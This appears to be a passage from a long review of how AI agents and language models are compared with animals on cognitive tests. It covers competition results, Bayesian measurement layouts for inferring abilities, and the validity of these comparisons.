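where A is the agent's average success rate across the conditions and M is its success rate in the worst one. An agent that succeeded 95% of the time in four conditions and 45% in the fifth would average 85% but score only 65%.

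Schneider and colleagues report that mice kept up high success rates under difficult conditions, while the organisers' own PPO agents often failed. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which also used PPO but averaged 96.8% and reached 94% in its worst condition, for a score of 95.4%. Its vision network had only two convolutional layers. A 24-layer network averaged 81% and fell to 51% in its worst condition.

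More varied experience didn't necessarily help. When Pham and colleagues added artificial rain, fog, darkness and colour changes to the training of a four-layer network, its score dropped from 87.7% to 59.8%. The winning agent benefited most from a step that rescales the brightness of each picture before the network processes it, which raised its worst result from 88% to 94%. The agent didn't have to learn that overall brightness is unimportant, because its designers had built this in, much as evolution may have done for mice.

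The winning score doesn't show that the agent beat the mice. The organisers gave entrants the success rates of three expert mice in each condition, but neither paper reports them. Mice counted as experts once they reached 70% at the full distance. Some of their failures may have had nothing to do with vision, since they ran less once they had drunk enough. Comparing how much performance dropped from normal to changed conditions would be fairer than comparing raw success rates.

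The mice and agents also had unequal experience. The mice needed about 13 training sessions, while the winning agent needed about 1.75 million steps. According to the organisers' guide to Mouse vs. AI, the mice trained only in normal conditions, so fog was new to them but not necessarily to the agents. But the mice in the recordings were 18 to 50 weeks old and had months of visual experience before they saw the virtual landscape.

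A second part of the competition tested whether agents process the scenes as mice do. The organisers recorded activity from tens of thousands of neurons in the visual areas of the mice's brains. They then showed each trained agent what the mice had seen and measured how well a linear formula could predict the neurons' activity from the activity in the agent's network. The best entry, a much deeper network, reached an average correlation of 0.1517, where 1 would be perfect prediction. The small network that had done so well at finding the target reached 0.1451. Both figures are low, though noise in the recordings would keep even a perfect model below 1. An agent can therefore do a mouse's task very reliably even when its network predicts only a little of the activity in a mouse's brain.

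### Bodies, motives and models trained on the internet

Even a perfect copy of an animal's surroundings leaves out its body and its needs. The simulated chicks could move in three ways and had one goal, whereas real chicks get hungry, thirsty and cold, and these needs affect where they go and what they see. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 173 Justin Wood*, Wood said that researchers may have to experiment with artificial bodies, as they have with artificial brains, before they can close the gap between animals and machines.

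A shared environment also doesn't make agents as cautious as animals. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) compared mice with reinforcement learning agents that had to avoid a predator, and found that the mice assessed the danger and avoided it, while the agents readily risked "death" to become slightly more efficient. A simulated death reduces an agent's reward only by as much as its designers decide, and then another episode begins. A mouse descends from animals that survived long enough to breed, so it may be careful even in a place where it has never been harmed. If the test rewards speed, the mouse's caution will look like a lack of skill.

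Matching the experience of animals and machines works best for ruling out one explanation of a difference in their performance. When chicks and agents see the same object on the same background and only the chicks can tell them apart, the agents' failure can't be due to a poorer choice of scenes. It could still be due to their learning algorithm, reward, body or amount of practice.

A language model that has already learned from the internet can't be matched with an animal on experience, because no animal could have the same experience and nobody can remove it from the model before a test. Researchers can instead train a new model on what a young animal or child sees, and some have used video from cameras worn on babies' heads. Garimella and colleagues object that such recordings miss important experiences from the first months or years of life. Whatever the new model learned, its test results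 would apply to that model and not to Claude or GPT.

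## Inferring an ability from a pattern of passes and failures

An agent that passes half its tests may be mediocre at every ability the tests require, or excellent at all but one. In the Animal-AI arena, getting hidden food can require an agent to spot a small sphere, remember where it went, climb a ramp and stay out of a death zone. Strength in one ability doesn't make up for weakness in another. If an agent has a 95% chance of managing each of the first three but only a 10% chance of avoiding the death zone, it will get the food about 9% of the time. Someone who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that the agent can't remember where hidden food is.

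The average also depends on which tasks the experimenter chose. The same agent would pass about 86% of similar tasks without a death zone, so its average over a mixed set could be anywhere from 9% to 86%.

A control task deals with this problem by removing one requirement. That works well for a single question, but a large set of tasks may involve seven or more abilities in different combinations. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* presents a statistical method for estimating all of them together. John Burden and colleagues developed the method and call it triangulation because it estimates an ability by comparing tasks that need that ability with tasks that don't.

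### Measurement layouts

The researchers first describe each task by its demands, which are measurable features such as how far away the food is or how long it stays out of sight. They then write formulas for how these demands and the agent's abilities determine its chance of passing. The demands, abilities and formulas make up a measurement layout.

Most of the formulas use the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Here x is the margin, which is the ability minus the demand. A margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a margin of −2 gives 12%. Abilities therefore have the same units as demands. An agent with a memory ability of 3 seconds has a 50% chance of remembering something for 3 seconds.

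For the O-PIAAGETS object permanence tasks, Burden and colleagues used a layout of this form:

P(pass) = (1 − n) × O × N × V + n × ν

- O is the chance that the agent copes with the food being out of sight. If nothing hides the food, O is 1. Otherwise it is σ(m − t) × σ(p − t × k), where m is the agent's memory ability, p is its object permanence ability, t is the number of seconds the food is out of sight and k is the number of alternative places where it could be.
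- N is the chance that the agent can get to the food. It starts with σ(f − d + b × x), where f is the agent's ability to cross flat ground, d is the distance and b is its bias towards the right. The value of x is 1 if the food is on the right, −1 if it is on the left and 0 if it is straight ahead. The researchers multiply this by the agent's chance of coping with any ramp, platform or death zone in the arena.
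- V is the chance that the agent can see the food. It is σ(v − (5 − g)), where v is the agent's visual ability and g is the size of the food.
- n is the noise level, from 0 to 1, which allows for results that the abilities don't explain. The constant ν is 1 minus the agent's average pass rate.

Multiplying O, N and V means a low value for any one of them makes success unlikely. If one ability could make up for another, the researchers would add the terms instead.

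The object permanence term is the most debatable part. It treats 4 seconds with 5 alternative places as being as hard as 2 seconds with 10. Psychologists usually discuss object permanence as something an animal has or lacks, so there was no established scale to use.

The researchers estimate abilities from the pattern of passes and failures. For most abilities, they start by treating every level as equally likely. They then raise the probability of levels that would make the observed results likely and lower the probability of the others. The exact calculation is too complicated, so a program approximates it by drawing sample combinations of ability levels. The average of the samples is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain the estimate is.

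A measurement layout needs results from only one agent, because the demands come from the task itself. Item response theory, a common way of scoring human tests, instead estimates each question's difficulty from how a whole group of people answered it, so a person's score can change when the group does. *Beyond the high score* (2025) also emphasises this difference. Not depending on a group is an advantage when testing AI, because new systems keep changing the group.

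### A worked example

This example uses two invented agents, two abilities and no noise. In the basic task, agent A has a margin of 2 in navigation and 1 in object permanence. Agent B has the reverse.

| Task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden food | 0.88 × 0.73 = 64% | 0.73 × 0.88 = 64% |
| Visible food | 88% | 73% |
| Hidden food, 2 units further away | 0.50 × 0.73 = 37% | 0.27 × 0.88 = 24% |

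Even ten thousand trials of the basic task would not distinguish these agents. Leaving the food in view would, because success would then depend only on navigation and not on object permanence. Moving the food further away would also distinguish them, because the extra distance lowers the weaker navigator's success rate more. A good set of tasks therefore varies each demand separately.

More trials also give stronger evidence. Suppose a researcher knows that an agent is either A or B, with equal odds, and sees it get visible food 9 times out of 10. The probability of getting those results in a given order is 0.88⁹ × 0.12 for agent A and 0.73⁹ × 0.27 for agent B. The first figure is about 2.4 times the second, so the probability that the agent is A rises from 50% to only about 70%. If the agent got the food 90 times out of 100, the odds in favour of A would be more than 5,000 to 1.

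A real analysis does the same with a continuous range of levels for every ability, so it usually needs many more trials.

### Thirty agents with known abilities

Nobody knows a real agent's true abilities, so Burden and colleagues tested the method on 30 synthetic agents. These were rules for generating a pass or a failure on each of 2,188 tasks, rather than programs that moved around the arena. One team of researchers invented the agents, and the other saw only the results and had to work out what the agents could do.

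| Type | Number | Example | What the second team concluded about the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5 | Passes half of all tasks at random | Random |
| One weakness | 11 | Passes 95% of tasks, but only 10% of those with a death zone | Has object permanence but struggles with death zones |
| Context-specific | 12 | Finds hidden food in cup tasks but not in the others | Weak object permanence and trouble with platforms |
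| Imitator | 2 | Goes to where it last saw the food | Has object permanence |

The second team described about 75% of the agents correctly and did particularly well on agents with one weakness. The example agent in the table passed only 53% of all tasks. The layout estimated its chance of coping with a death zone at 8%, close to the true 10%, and with a ramp at nearly 100%. The team also identified the two agents that favoured one side.

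The numerical estimates are harder to judge. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error (root mean square error) for object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents. Guessing 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.29 if the true values had been spread evenly over the scale, or 0.5 if every agent had either completely had or completely lacked the ability. The estimates would be only slightly better than guessing in the first case, but much better in the second. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, the error fell to 0.13.

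### What the experts left out

The layout can estimate only what its designers thought to include. One agent nearly always failed when a very green wall hid the food. The second team had left wall colour out of the layout, so it concluded that the agent had a slight weakness with death zones.

The team had also left out the type of task, which caused problems with the context-specific agents. The agent in the table found hidden food only in cup tasks. These were the only hidden-food tasks without platforms, so its failures on the other hidden-food tasks looked partly like a problem with platforms. The team could not rule out that explanation from the results.

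The failures on the two imitators are the most serious, because the tests were meant largely to distinguish such agents from those with object permanence. The imitators' rule fails only in some chick tasks with a blackout. Only 36 chick tasks hid the food, compared with 359 cup tasks and 191 grid tasks. One of the imitators passed 99% of all tasks, and its few failures had little effect on the estimates.

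Burden and colleagues suggest giving the chick tasks more weight when an agent does well on everything else. Another remedy would be to record whether the food in each task is still where the agent last saw it. The layout could then include a separate chance of success for tasks where it isn't.

Even correctly chosen abilities can be hard to separate. One agent had object permanence but a poor memory, and the second team judged it slightly weak in both. In the layout, forgetting the food and failing to understand that it still exists both lower O, and both become more likely the longer the food stays out of sight.

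### Good predictions from a wrong description

The researchers also checked whether each agent's profile could predict its results on tasks left out of the analysis. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25. For 21 of the 30 agents, the layout did better than predicting the agent's average pass rate every time. It tied for four agents and did worse for five.

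The layout's predictions were among the most accurate for the agent that found hidden food only in cup tasks. They scored 0.012, compared with 0.250 for the average (lower is better), although the layout's description of the agent was partly wrong. The held-out tasks came from the same set, so platforms were still linked to task type. The prediction could easily fail on a new cup task with a platform. Accurate predictions on similar tasks therefore don't establish that a profile names the right abilities.

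The average predicted results better than the layout did for the two imitators and for the agent that passed everything. For the perfect agent, the layout scored 0.022, the same as if it had predicted about an 85% chance of success each time. The formula is a more likely cause of this than the starting assumptions, because it makes near-certain success impossible on the hardest tasks. The agent's estimated memory ability was 4.8 seconds, close to the top of the scale, but σ(4.8 − 4) gives it only a 69% chance of remembering food that is out of sight for 4 seconds. Burden and colleagues attribute the score to the starting assumptions, which can never completely rule out failure, but these should have had little effect because the analysis included about 1,750 passes in a row.

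### Sixty-eight competition entries

For real agents, the researchers used 68 entries from the 2019 Animal-AI Olympics and 69 tests that required only simple movement towards food. The layout for these agents was much smaller, with two abilities (navigation and vision), a bias to one side and noise.

The two best entries, Trrrrr and ironbar, each passed 99% of the tests and scored near the top of both scales. The tests were too easy to show how good these entries were or how they differed.

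The method was more useful for agents with middling scores, though 69 results per agent left a lot of uncertainty. Juohmaru passed 54% of the tests and daydayup passed 52%. Juohmaru's estimated navigation ability was 2.50 (standard deviation 1.08), and daydayup's was 3.48 (standard deviation 1.26). The two estimates overlap so much that daydayup may not have been the better navigator.

An ability estimate in a profile can also stay close to its starting value because the tests provided little information about that ability. An agent called cocel passed 36% of the tests, and its navigation estimate was close to zero, at 0.25 on a scale up to 5.3. Its visual ability estimate was much higher, at 1.07 on a scale up to 1.9 with a standard deviation of 0.51, but this was close to the layout's starting estimate, which had an average of 0.95 and a standard deviation of about 0.55. The tests therefore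 added almost no information about cocel's vision, probably because an agent that rarely gets to the food gives little evidence of whether it saw it.

Burden and colleagues recommend focusing on tests near the point where an agent starts to fail. In the worked example, more trials at a distance both agents could easily cover would add little, while trials at a few greater distances would help locate each agent's limit.

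The researchers left out a random fifth of the tests. For agents that had passed between 20% and 70% of the tests, the layout predicted the left-out results better than the average did. The study included no children, and *The Animal-AI Environment* reports children's results by level without inferring separate abilities from them.

### Describing the demands of language-model tests

Researchers have since used measurement layouts on other kinds of agent. *Beyond the high score* applies them to the Melting Pot contest, which tests how AI agents cooperate, to infer the abilities behind the agents' scores.

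Language models present a new difficulty because the demands of a written question are harder to measure than the distance to a piece of food. To address this, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above. The scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and features such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of five people (average correlation 0.86).

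A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues exclude questions that make a higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. They point out that repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower the average to below 40% but leave the ability at 4.3.

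This method is simpler than a measurement layout but separates abilities less thoroughly. A question rated 4 for natural science can also be rated 4 for logical reasoning, and a model that fails it might be weak in either. Still, a statistical model that used the ratings predicted which questions a language model would get right, and on new kinds of task it did better than methods that worked directly from the text.

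Other researchers have begun to put demand ratings to practical use. *Scales++* (2025) uses them to pick small sets of questions that are cheaper to run, and *RouteAlign* (2026) chooses a model for a task by matching the task's demands to the profiles of the available models.

We can't yet infer much about physical situations from this, because most of the tests that Zhou and colleagues examined required no spatial or physical reasoning, and all of the tests were text-based.

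### Object permanence in six language models

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original use of measurement layouts. It profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on abilities including object permanence, using 19,535 mostly text-based items.

The researchers began with 18 abilities and had two language models rate how much of each ability an item required. The two models' ratings hardly agreed for attention or for remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. Difficult items also tended to require many abilities, which made some of the remaining 16 almost impossible to tell apart. They merged these into eight groups, one of which combines planning with spatial reasoning, imagining future events and remembering how to do things. A low score for that group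 doesn't show which of the four abilities is weak.

They also had to decide how abilities combine. Suppose an agent has a margin of 5 in navigation and −3 in object permanence. Averaging the margins gives 1, and a 73% chance of success. Multiplying the two probabilities, as Burden and colleagues did, gives 5%. Prunty and colleagues used a compromise in which the weakest ability counts most:

z = α − log[(1/K) × Σ e^(−mₖ)]

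Here mₖ is the margin for ability k, K is the number of abilities the item requires and α is a constant. The chance of success is σ(z), which is about 9% in this example if α is 0.

The researchers tried this on 20 synthetic agents. For each of the eight groups, the correlation between true and estimated abilities was between 0.76 and 0.92. This is an easier test than the one with two teams, because the researchers used the same formula to create the agents' results and to analyse them. It can't show whether real models' abilities combine as the formula assumes.

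Another problem is that raising all of an agent's abilities by 1 and lowering the constant α by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged, so one agent's results aren't enough to determine its overall level. When each synthetic agent had its own α, the correlation between true and estimated overall levels was only 0.12. It rose to 0.98 when all the agents shared one α, but then adding or removing an agent can change the other agents' estimated levels. Sharing α therefore loses part of the advantage over item response theory, although each agent's relative strengths and weaknesses are less affected.

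Object permanence had the lowest average estimate of the eight groups. The table shows the six models' estimates for object permanence and for instrumental reasoning, which covers causes and the uses of objects.

| Model | Items passed | Instrumental reasoning | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.3% | 1.44 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.4% | 1.32 | 0.11 |
| o4-mini | 61.8% | 1.71 | −0.10 |
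| GPT-5-nano | 56.0% | 1.30 | −0.34 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.7% | 2.05 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8% | −0.51 | 1.58 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fewest items but has by far the highest estimate for object permanence and by far the lowest for instrumental reasoning. The high estimate could reflect a real strength, or similar failures may have counted against instrumental reasoning in this model and against object permanence in the others. Object permanence was also the hardest of the eight abilities to separate statistically from the rest. Its strongest correlation with another ability's estimate averaged 0.73 in absolute value across the six models.

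The formula alone doesn't explain the low average, because the models passed only 45.8% of the items that required object permanence, compared with at least 56% of the items in each of the other groups. But those items also required other abilities, and they mostly asked about unseen people and objects in a text. Prunty and colleagues tested the models on their own, and note that an agent gets much of its object permanence from its software if that software keeps track of things out of view.

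## Are comparisons between animals and machines valid?

Comparing a machine's score with an animal's makes sense only if both took the test on fair terms and the test measures the same ability in each. Critics have questioned both assumptions. They have also asked how reliable the animal research is and whether a machine's score has any practical use.

### Fair conditions for both sides

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is what a person or system knows or can work out, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, infants constantly drop their toys, but they look longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface. They may therefore know that things fall, and drop toys just because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should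 be equally careful when interpreting machines' failures, and suggests three ways to make comparisons with people fairer.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to give the machine human limits. People see a picture through eyes of limited sharpness, while an image-recognition network receives every pixel, so the network's mistakes on very slightly altered pictures may not reflect as deep a difference as they seem to. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for alterations that still caused errors. The alterations that made the networks label a cat as a dog also fooled people who saw the picture briefly.

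Researchers can also test people under the machine's limits. Some networks label a meaningless striped pattern "crossword puzzle", which is less bizarre than it seems because the networks have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague had people choose from a few labels on that list, they agreed with the networks more often than expected by chance.

A fair comparison sometimes requires different test materials for animals and machines. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but they suddenly fail once the patch shrinks below a critical size. Neural networks show the same sudden drop when researchers select the patches by testing networks. They had seemed to get worse gradually when the patches were selected by testing people.

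These experiments all tested picture recognition, but testing people under the machine's limits would also be a useful check in the Animal-AI arena. If children who saw only still pictures, as the language models did, also turned past the food, the near misses would be poor evidence that the models search worse than children.

Making a test fairer doesn't always close the gap in performance. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, and his vocal tract can't explain that failure. Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best of nine convolutional networks was still near chance after a million. The people and the networks saw the same simple pictures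 and had the same two possible answers. Those networks are now far out of date, but their failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than a low score in an unfamiliar game.

### Comparing machines with an idealised human

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics who compare machines with humans often show "anthropofabulation", the bias of defining mental abilities by human standards while exaggerating how well humans meet them. This bias has also distorted animal research. In some comparisons, children sat on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger through Plexiglas, and researchers overlooked how much the children's surroundings might have helped them.

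Critics often say that neural networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that people undercount the human examples. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes takes in about 6,000 to 7,200 images. The brain also replays experiences during sleep. Buckner thinks tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count than the single example that common sense suggests.

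This correction is reasonable, but it doesn't account for every gap in practice. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on over 100 million games against versions of itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000. To match that, Lee's brain would have had to replay every game about 2,000 times.

Buckner also distrusts words like "real" and "genuine" in these debates. Some critics have reserved "real" learning for those who can demonstrate what they have learned from formal definitions, which would mean that children don't really learn to walk. Critics can also raise the standard each time a machine meets it. The best protection against this is to set the standard before the test, as Voudouris, Liu and colleagues did in their study of object permanence.

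None of this is evidence that machines have the disputed abilities, and Buckner doesn't claim it is. If people share a machine's weakness, that weakness is no longer evidence that the two are different, but they could still differ in other ways.

### When help reveals an ability and when it supplies one

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the biased assumption that a failed test always means a missing ability. Evaluators can address this bias by removing other possible causes of failure, but the help they give a system may supply the ability the test was meant to measure.

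In some cases, helping a model with a test clearly reveals an ability it already has. Hu and Frank tested whether language models are sensitive to grammar. Models often did worse when asked which of two sentences was better than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. Answering questions about grammar is a separate skill from being sensitive to it, so removing the question didn't give the models that sensitivity.

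Extra computation can also reveal an ability. Researchers can choose how many times an experimental model called Huginn repeats its internal processing before it answers. One question asked what was too big when someone trying to put glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after a few repetitions, but after more repetitions, with no new information, it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

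Other cases are harder to judge. Webb and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could match or beat people at letter puzzles, such as changing pqrs in the same way that abc changes to abd. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tried the puzzles with a reordered alphabet. People still did well, but the models did worse. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models did badly unless they could run code.

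Millière and Rathkopf think that counting may well explain the gap between people and models, because people can look back at the reordered alphabet and so have less trouble counting. But finding the next letter in an unfamiliar alphabet is arguably part of the analogy. If it is, a model that runs code to find the letter is getting help with the ability being tested. Whether such help is fair depends on how the researchers define that ability. Pen and paper, for example, are fair help in a test of algebra but not in a test of mental arithmetic. Researchers should therefore define the ability before they see the scores.

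A practical check is to give the same help to a simple program that lacks the ability being tested. If the program passes, the help was enough on its own. In the radial arm maze, for instance, software could show the agent a list of the arms it has visited. A program with no memory could pass by choosing any arm that wasn't on the list, so the list would supply the memory. If the model writes the list itself, however, it has to decide what to record, so the test measures memory aided by notes. The pointing tool for the robot arm provided much less of what was being tested, because a program given only the tool's output would still have to work out how to get the plate onto the stove.

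Comparisons between people and machines also require giving both equal help. In one study, people handled complicated sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. The models may have learned something from the examples, just as the people may have learned something from their training.

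### Whether the test measures the same thing

The case for giving animal tests to machines starts from what *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) calls the cognition thesis, the idea that cognition can arise in systems with very different structures if their parts are arranged in the right way. Researchers have already looked for cognition in bees, octopuses and even slime moulds, so they have long experience of testing subjects very unlike people.

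Voudouris and colleagues also point out that the mistakes animal researchers have learned to avoid have close parallels in AI. Language models have often done badly at sums with large numbers, partly because of how they receive text. The text is split into chunks called tokens, and a common number like 100 may be a single token, so a sum such as 100100100 + 999999 reaches the model in awkward pieces. When researchers reduced this problem, the models did much better. Their earlier low scores might have suggested that they didn't understand numbers. The original test had misled researchers about arithmetic, much as a moving container once misled them about dogs and hidden objects.

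The case against these comparisons is that animal tests work partly because experimenters know how animals go wrong. They take precautions against fear, hunger and smell, none of which could affect a language model's score. These precautions don't guard against a model having read a description of the experiment, or a network having lost an old skill while learning a new one. Controls that are good enough for a crow may therefore miss the most likely explanations of a machine's score. Even a close copy of a published experiment can have this problem. Bugaud based each CheeseBench task on a specific rodent procedure, but the text version of the water maze still showed the "hidden" platform.

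Evolution gives researchers another reason to trust comparisons between animals. Humans and chimpanzees shared an ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, so if both pass a test, they may well have inherited the same ability. Scrub jays and cuttlefish last shared an ancestor over 550 million years ago, yet both seem to remember what they ate or stored, and where and when they did so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that they may have evolved this ability separately because both face an unreliable food supply. Neither argument applies to a language model. Its training on text that people wrote is a good reason to expect human-like answers, but a much weaker reason to expect human-like ways of searching for food.

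Animals, too, sometimes pass tests in ways experimenters don't expect. In a 1967 experiment, chimpanzees looked at a picture and then had to choose the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which choice to make in which situation, rather than comparing the pictures. In a similar experiment, pigeons memorised the answers when there were only 24 pictures but switched to a general rule when there were up to 768. So even within a single species, whether the procedure measured memory or matching depended on the number of pictures.

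This weakens the idea that a test has one fixed meaning for animals and becomes ambiguous only when it is given to machines. In both experiments, the researchers found out how the animals were solving the task by changing it, and they can do the same with machines. A large set of tasks won't rule out memorisation on its own, though, because 768 pictures may be too many for a pigeon to memorise but are few for a neural network.

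Solving a problem in an unusual way doesn't necessarily count against a machine. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any method unlike the human one can't be real competence. A network that has learned a general method of adding can add, even if people use a different method, but a table of memorised sums can't, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. A test of whether an agent can find hidden objects is therefore mainly a test of whether its method works in new situations. The method itself matters if the agent is meant to be a model of how crows find them.

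### Morgan's Canon for machines

Buckner recommends Morgan's Canon, the rule that favours explanations in terms of "lower" faculties, as a corrective in the study of machines as well as animals. It would discourage researchers from crediting a chatbot with insight just because it writes fluently. But what counts as a simple explanation is different for a machine. A language model can easily memorise the answers to 10,000 problems, which would be astonishing in a crow, so memorisation is the first explanation to check for a model and one of the least likely for a crow.

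When an animal passes a cognition test, the usual rival explanation is associative learning. That explanation is too vague for a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent learns all its skills from reward. The researcher has to name a specific habit for the test to rule out, such as "steer towards the largest patch of green".

Researchers also disagree about which explanation to prefer when the evidence doesn't settle the question. Some psychologists treat associative learning like the null hypothesis in statistics, as the explanation that stands until someone disproves it. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Brian Huss object that sceptics have to justify favouring their own hypothesis. Similarly, the claim that a language model is "only matching patterns" may well be true in a given case, but it is a claim about how the model works and needs evidence like any other.

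Morgan's Canon is more useful for designing experiments than for interpreting them. Researchers can use it to think of the simplest system that could pass a test, and then build that system. With animals this is usually a thought experiment, but with AI researchers can write the program and run it.

### Psychological words

In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Shevlin and Halina (2019) think that words such as "memory" and "learning" cause little confusion when applied to machines. They worry more about terms like "agency", "perception" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others). Psychologists still disagree about which animals these terms fit. The terms can also suggest that a machine has moral status or human-level intelligence, and they may keep researchers from noticing when it does something new that needs its own name.

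Shevlin and Halina's main example is ToMnet, a network that learned to predict the behaviour of simple agents by watching them move around a grid. It passed a false-belief test, in which the right prediction is that an agent will act on outdated information. Psychologists would say that ToMnet predicted behaviour from earlier behaviour, without attributing beliefs to anyone. Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result valuable. Psychologists had long suspected that an animal could pass such tests in this way, but they couldn't demonstrate it because nobody knows everything an animal has learned. ToMnet's success revealed a weakness in a test used on animals and children.

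Animal researchers address the naming problem by adding the word "functional". Adult meerkats bring young pups injured prey, and do this less as the pups grow. Researchers call this functional teaching because it does what teaching does, whether or not the adults are aware of what the pups know. Similarly, an agent that reliably finds hidden objects in well-controlled tests could be said to have functional object permanence, a term that describes what the agent does but leaves open how it does it.

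However, caution about words can go too far. Millière and Rathkopf warn against defining an ability partly by the physical material that produces it. If object permanence requires neurons by definition, no computer can have it, and testing computers for it is pointless.

### How sound is the animal research?

Many of the animal findings described so far come from very few animals, such as four crows, eight chicks or a single successful rook. Small samples matter less when each animal does many trials. If an animal chooses between two cups 60 times and gets 45 right, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is less than 1 in 10,000. One such animal is good evidence that at least one member of its species can do the task, but very poor evidence of how many others could. Researchers who want to say that an AI agent is better than crows need to know how crows vary, and four birds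 are too few to measure that.

A thousand runs of one language model provide little evidence about other models, just as a thousand trials with one crow provide little evidence about other crows.

Some well-known results have also failed to hold up. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of Mitchell's lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, gives an example from research on infants, which uses many of the same methods as research on animals. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and almost all the infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber had bounced at the top of the hill, but only when it got help. When it bounced in both scenes, the infants had no preference. The original study's first author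 replied that the new scenes had made the climber's goal unclear. In 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

Mitchell tells this story partly to credit psychologists, who kept looking for other explanations for 17 years, which rarely happens with tests of AI. But anyone who had used the 2007 result to argue that machines lack a preference that infants have would no longer have a basis for the comparison.

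Failed replications damage some tests much more than others. If food rolls behind the left-hand wall, that is the right place to look whatever earlier experiments found, and a researcher can still measure whether an agent looks there. A failed replication would undermine only the claim that the agent does better or worse than a certain animal. Preference tests are more vulnerable because they have no right answer apart from what infants or animals do.

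*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reduce this risk when comparing language models with people. It converts 258 psychology experiments from 100 papers into a format that produces both a web page for people and a matching prompt for models. The researchers collected new answers from people for 15 of the experiments to check the original data, then measured how much of the variation in people's average answers each of 50 models could account for. The best model accounted for 59% on text experiments and 43% on video experiments. Comparing one half of the human participants with the other gave 93% and 92%. The models therefore answer differently from people, but this isn't always a failure, because some questions, such as who is to blame for an accident, have no correct answer.

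A different complaint is that comparative psychology is centred on humans. Its researchers usually start with a human ability and ask which other species have it. Someone who assumed that a mental map must come from sight, for example, would overlook the maps that bats and dolphins may build from echoes. Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, but want researchers to treat them as a guide to where to look, not as a requirement. This answers the complaint only in part, because tests that start with human abilities may still miss an ability that an AI system has but no human or animal does.

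There are also doubts about the theory behind all these experiments. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, says that psychology has weak theoretical foundations and relies too heavily on tests for effects, while AI research tends to mistake its own products for theories of cognition or even for minds. Joining the two fields could combine their faults. The causal explanation of crows' failures with the U-tube is a good example of psychology's problems, and giving a machine the same task wouldn't make the theory clearer.

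### Whether the scores predict anything useful

Suppose a company is choosing between two warehouse robots, and one does better on tests with hidden objects. The company would want to know whether that robot will also lose fewer packages. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast later results, such as the number of packages lost.

The experiments in the Animal-AI arena and CheeseBench don't settle whether these comparisons are valid. They compared agents' scores with those of animals, children and simple programs, but not with the same agents' later performance at a job. The robot experiment that Cherepanov and colleagues cite is a reason for caution, because the robot's score on practised tasks would have been a very poor predictor of how it coped with unfamiliar work.

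Mitchell says that AI models' benchmark scores rarely predict what the models can do in the real world, and takes this as a sign that most benchmarks lack construct validity: they don't measure the ability they are supposed to measure. The two problems often occur together, but a test can have one without the other. When questioners knew the answers, Clever Hans's score with one of them predicted his score with the next very well, even though it didn't measure his ability to do arithmetic. And a perfect test of object permanence might predict very little about what a robot can do if it drops most of what it picks up.

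Predictive validity would be simple to measure in principle. Researchers could test 20 robots on hidden objects, put them to work and see whether the robots with higher scores lost fewer packages. They would also need scores from the control tasks in which the objects stay visible. If those scores predicted the losses equally well, the hidden-object test would add no predictive value, and the robots' general skill at moving around would be enough to explain the results.

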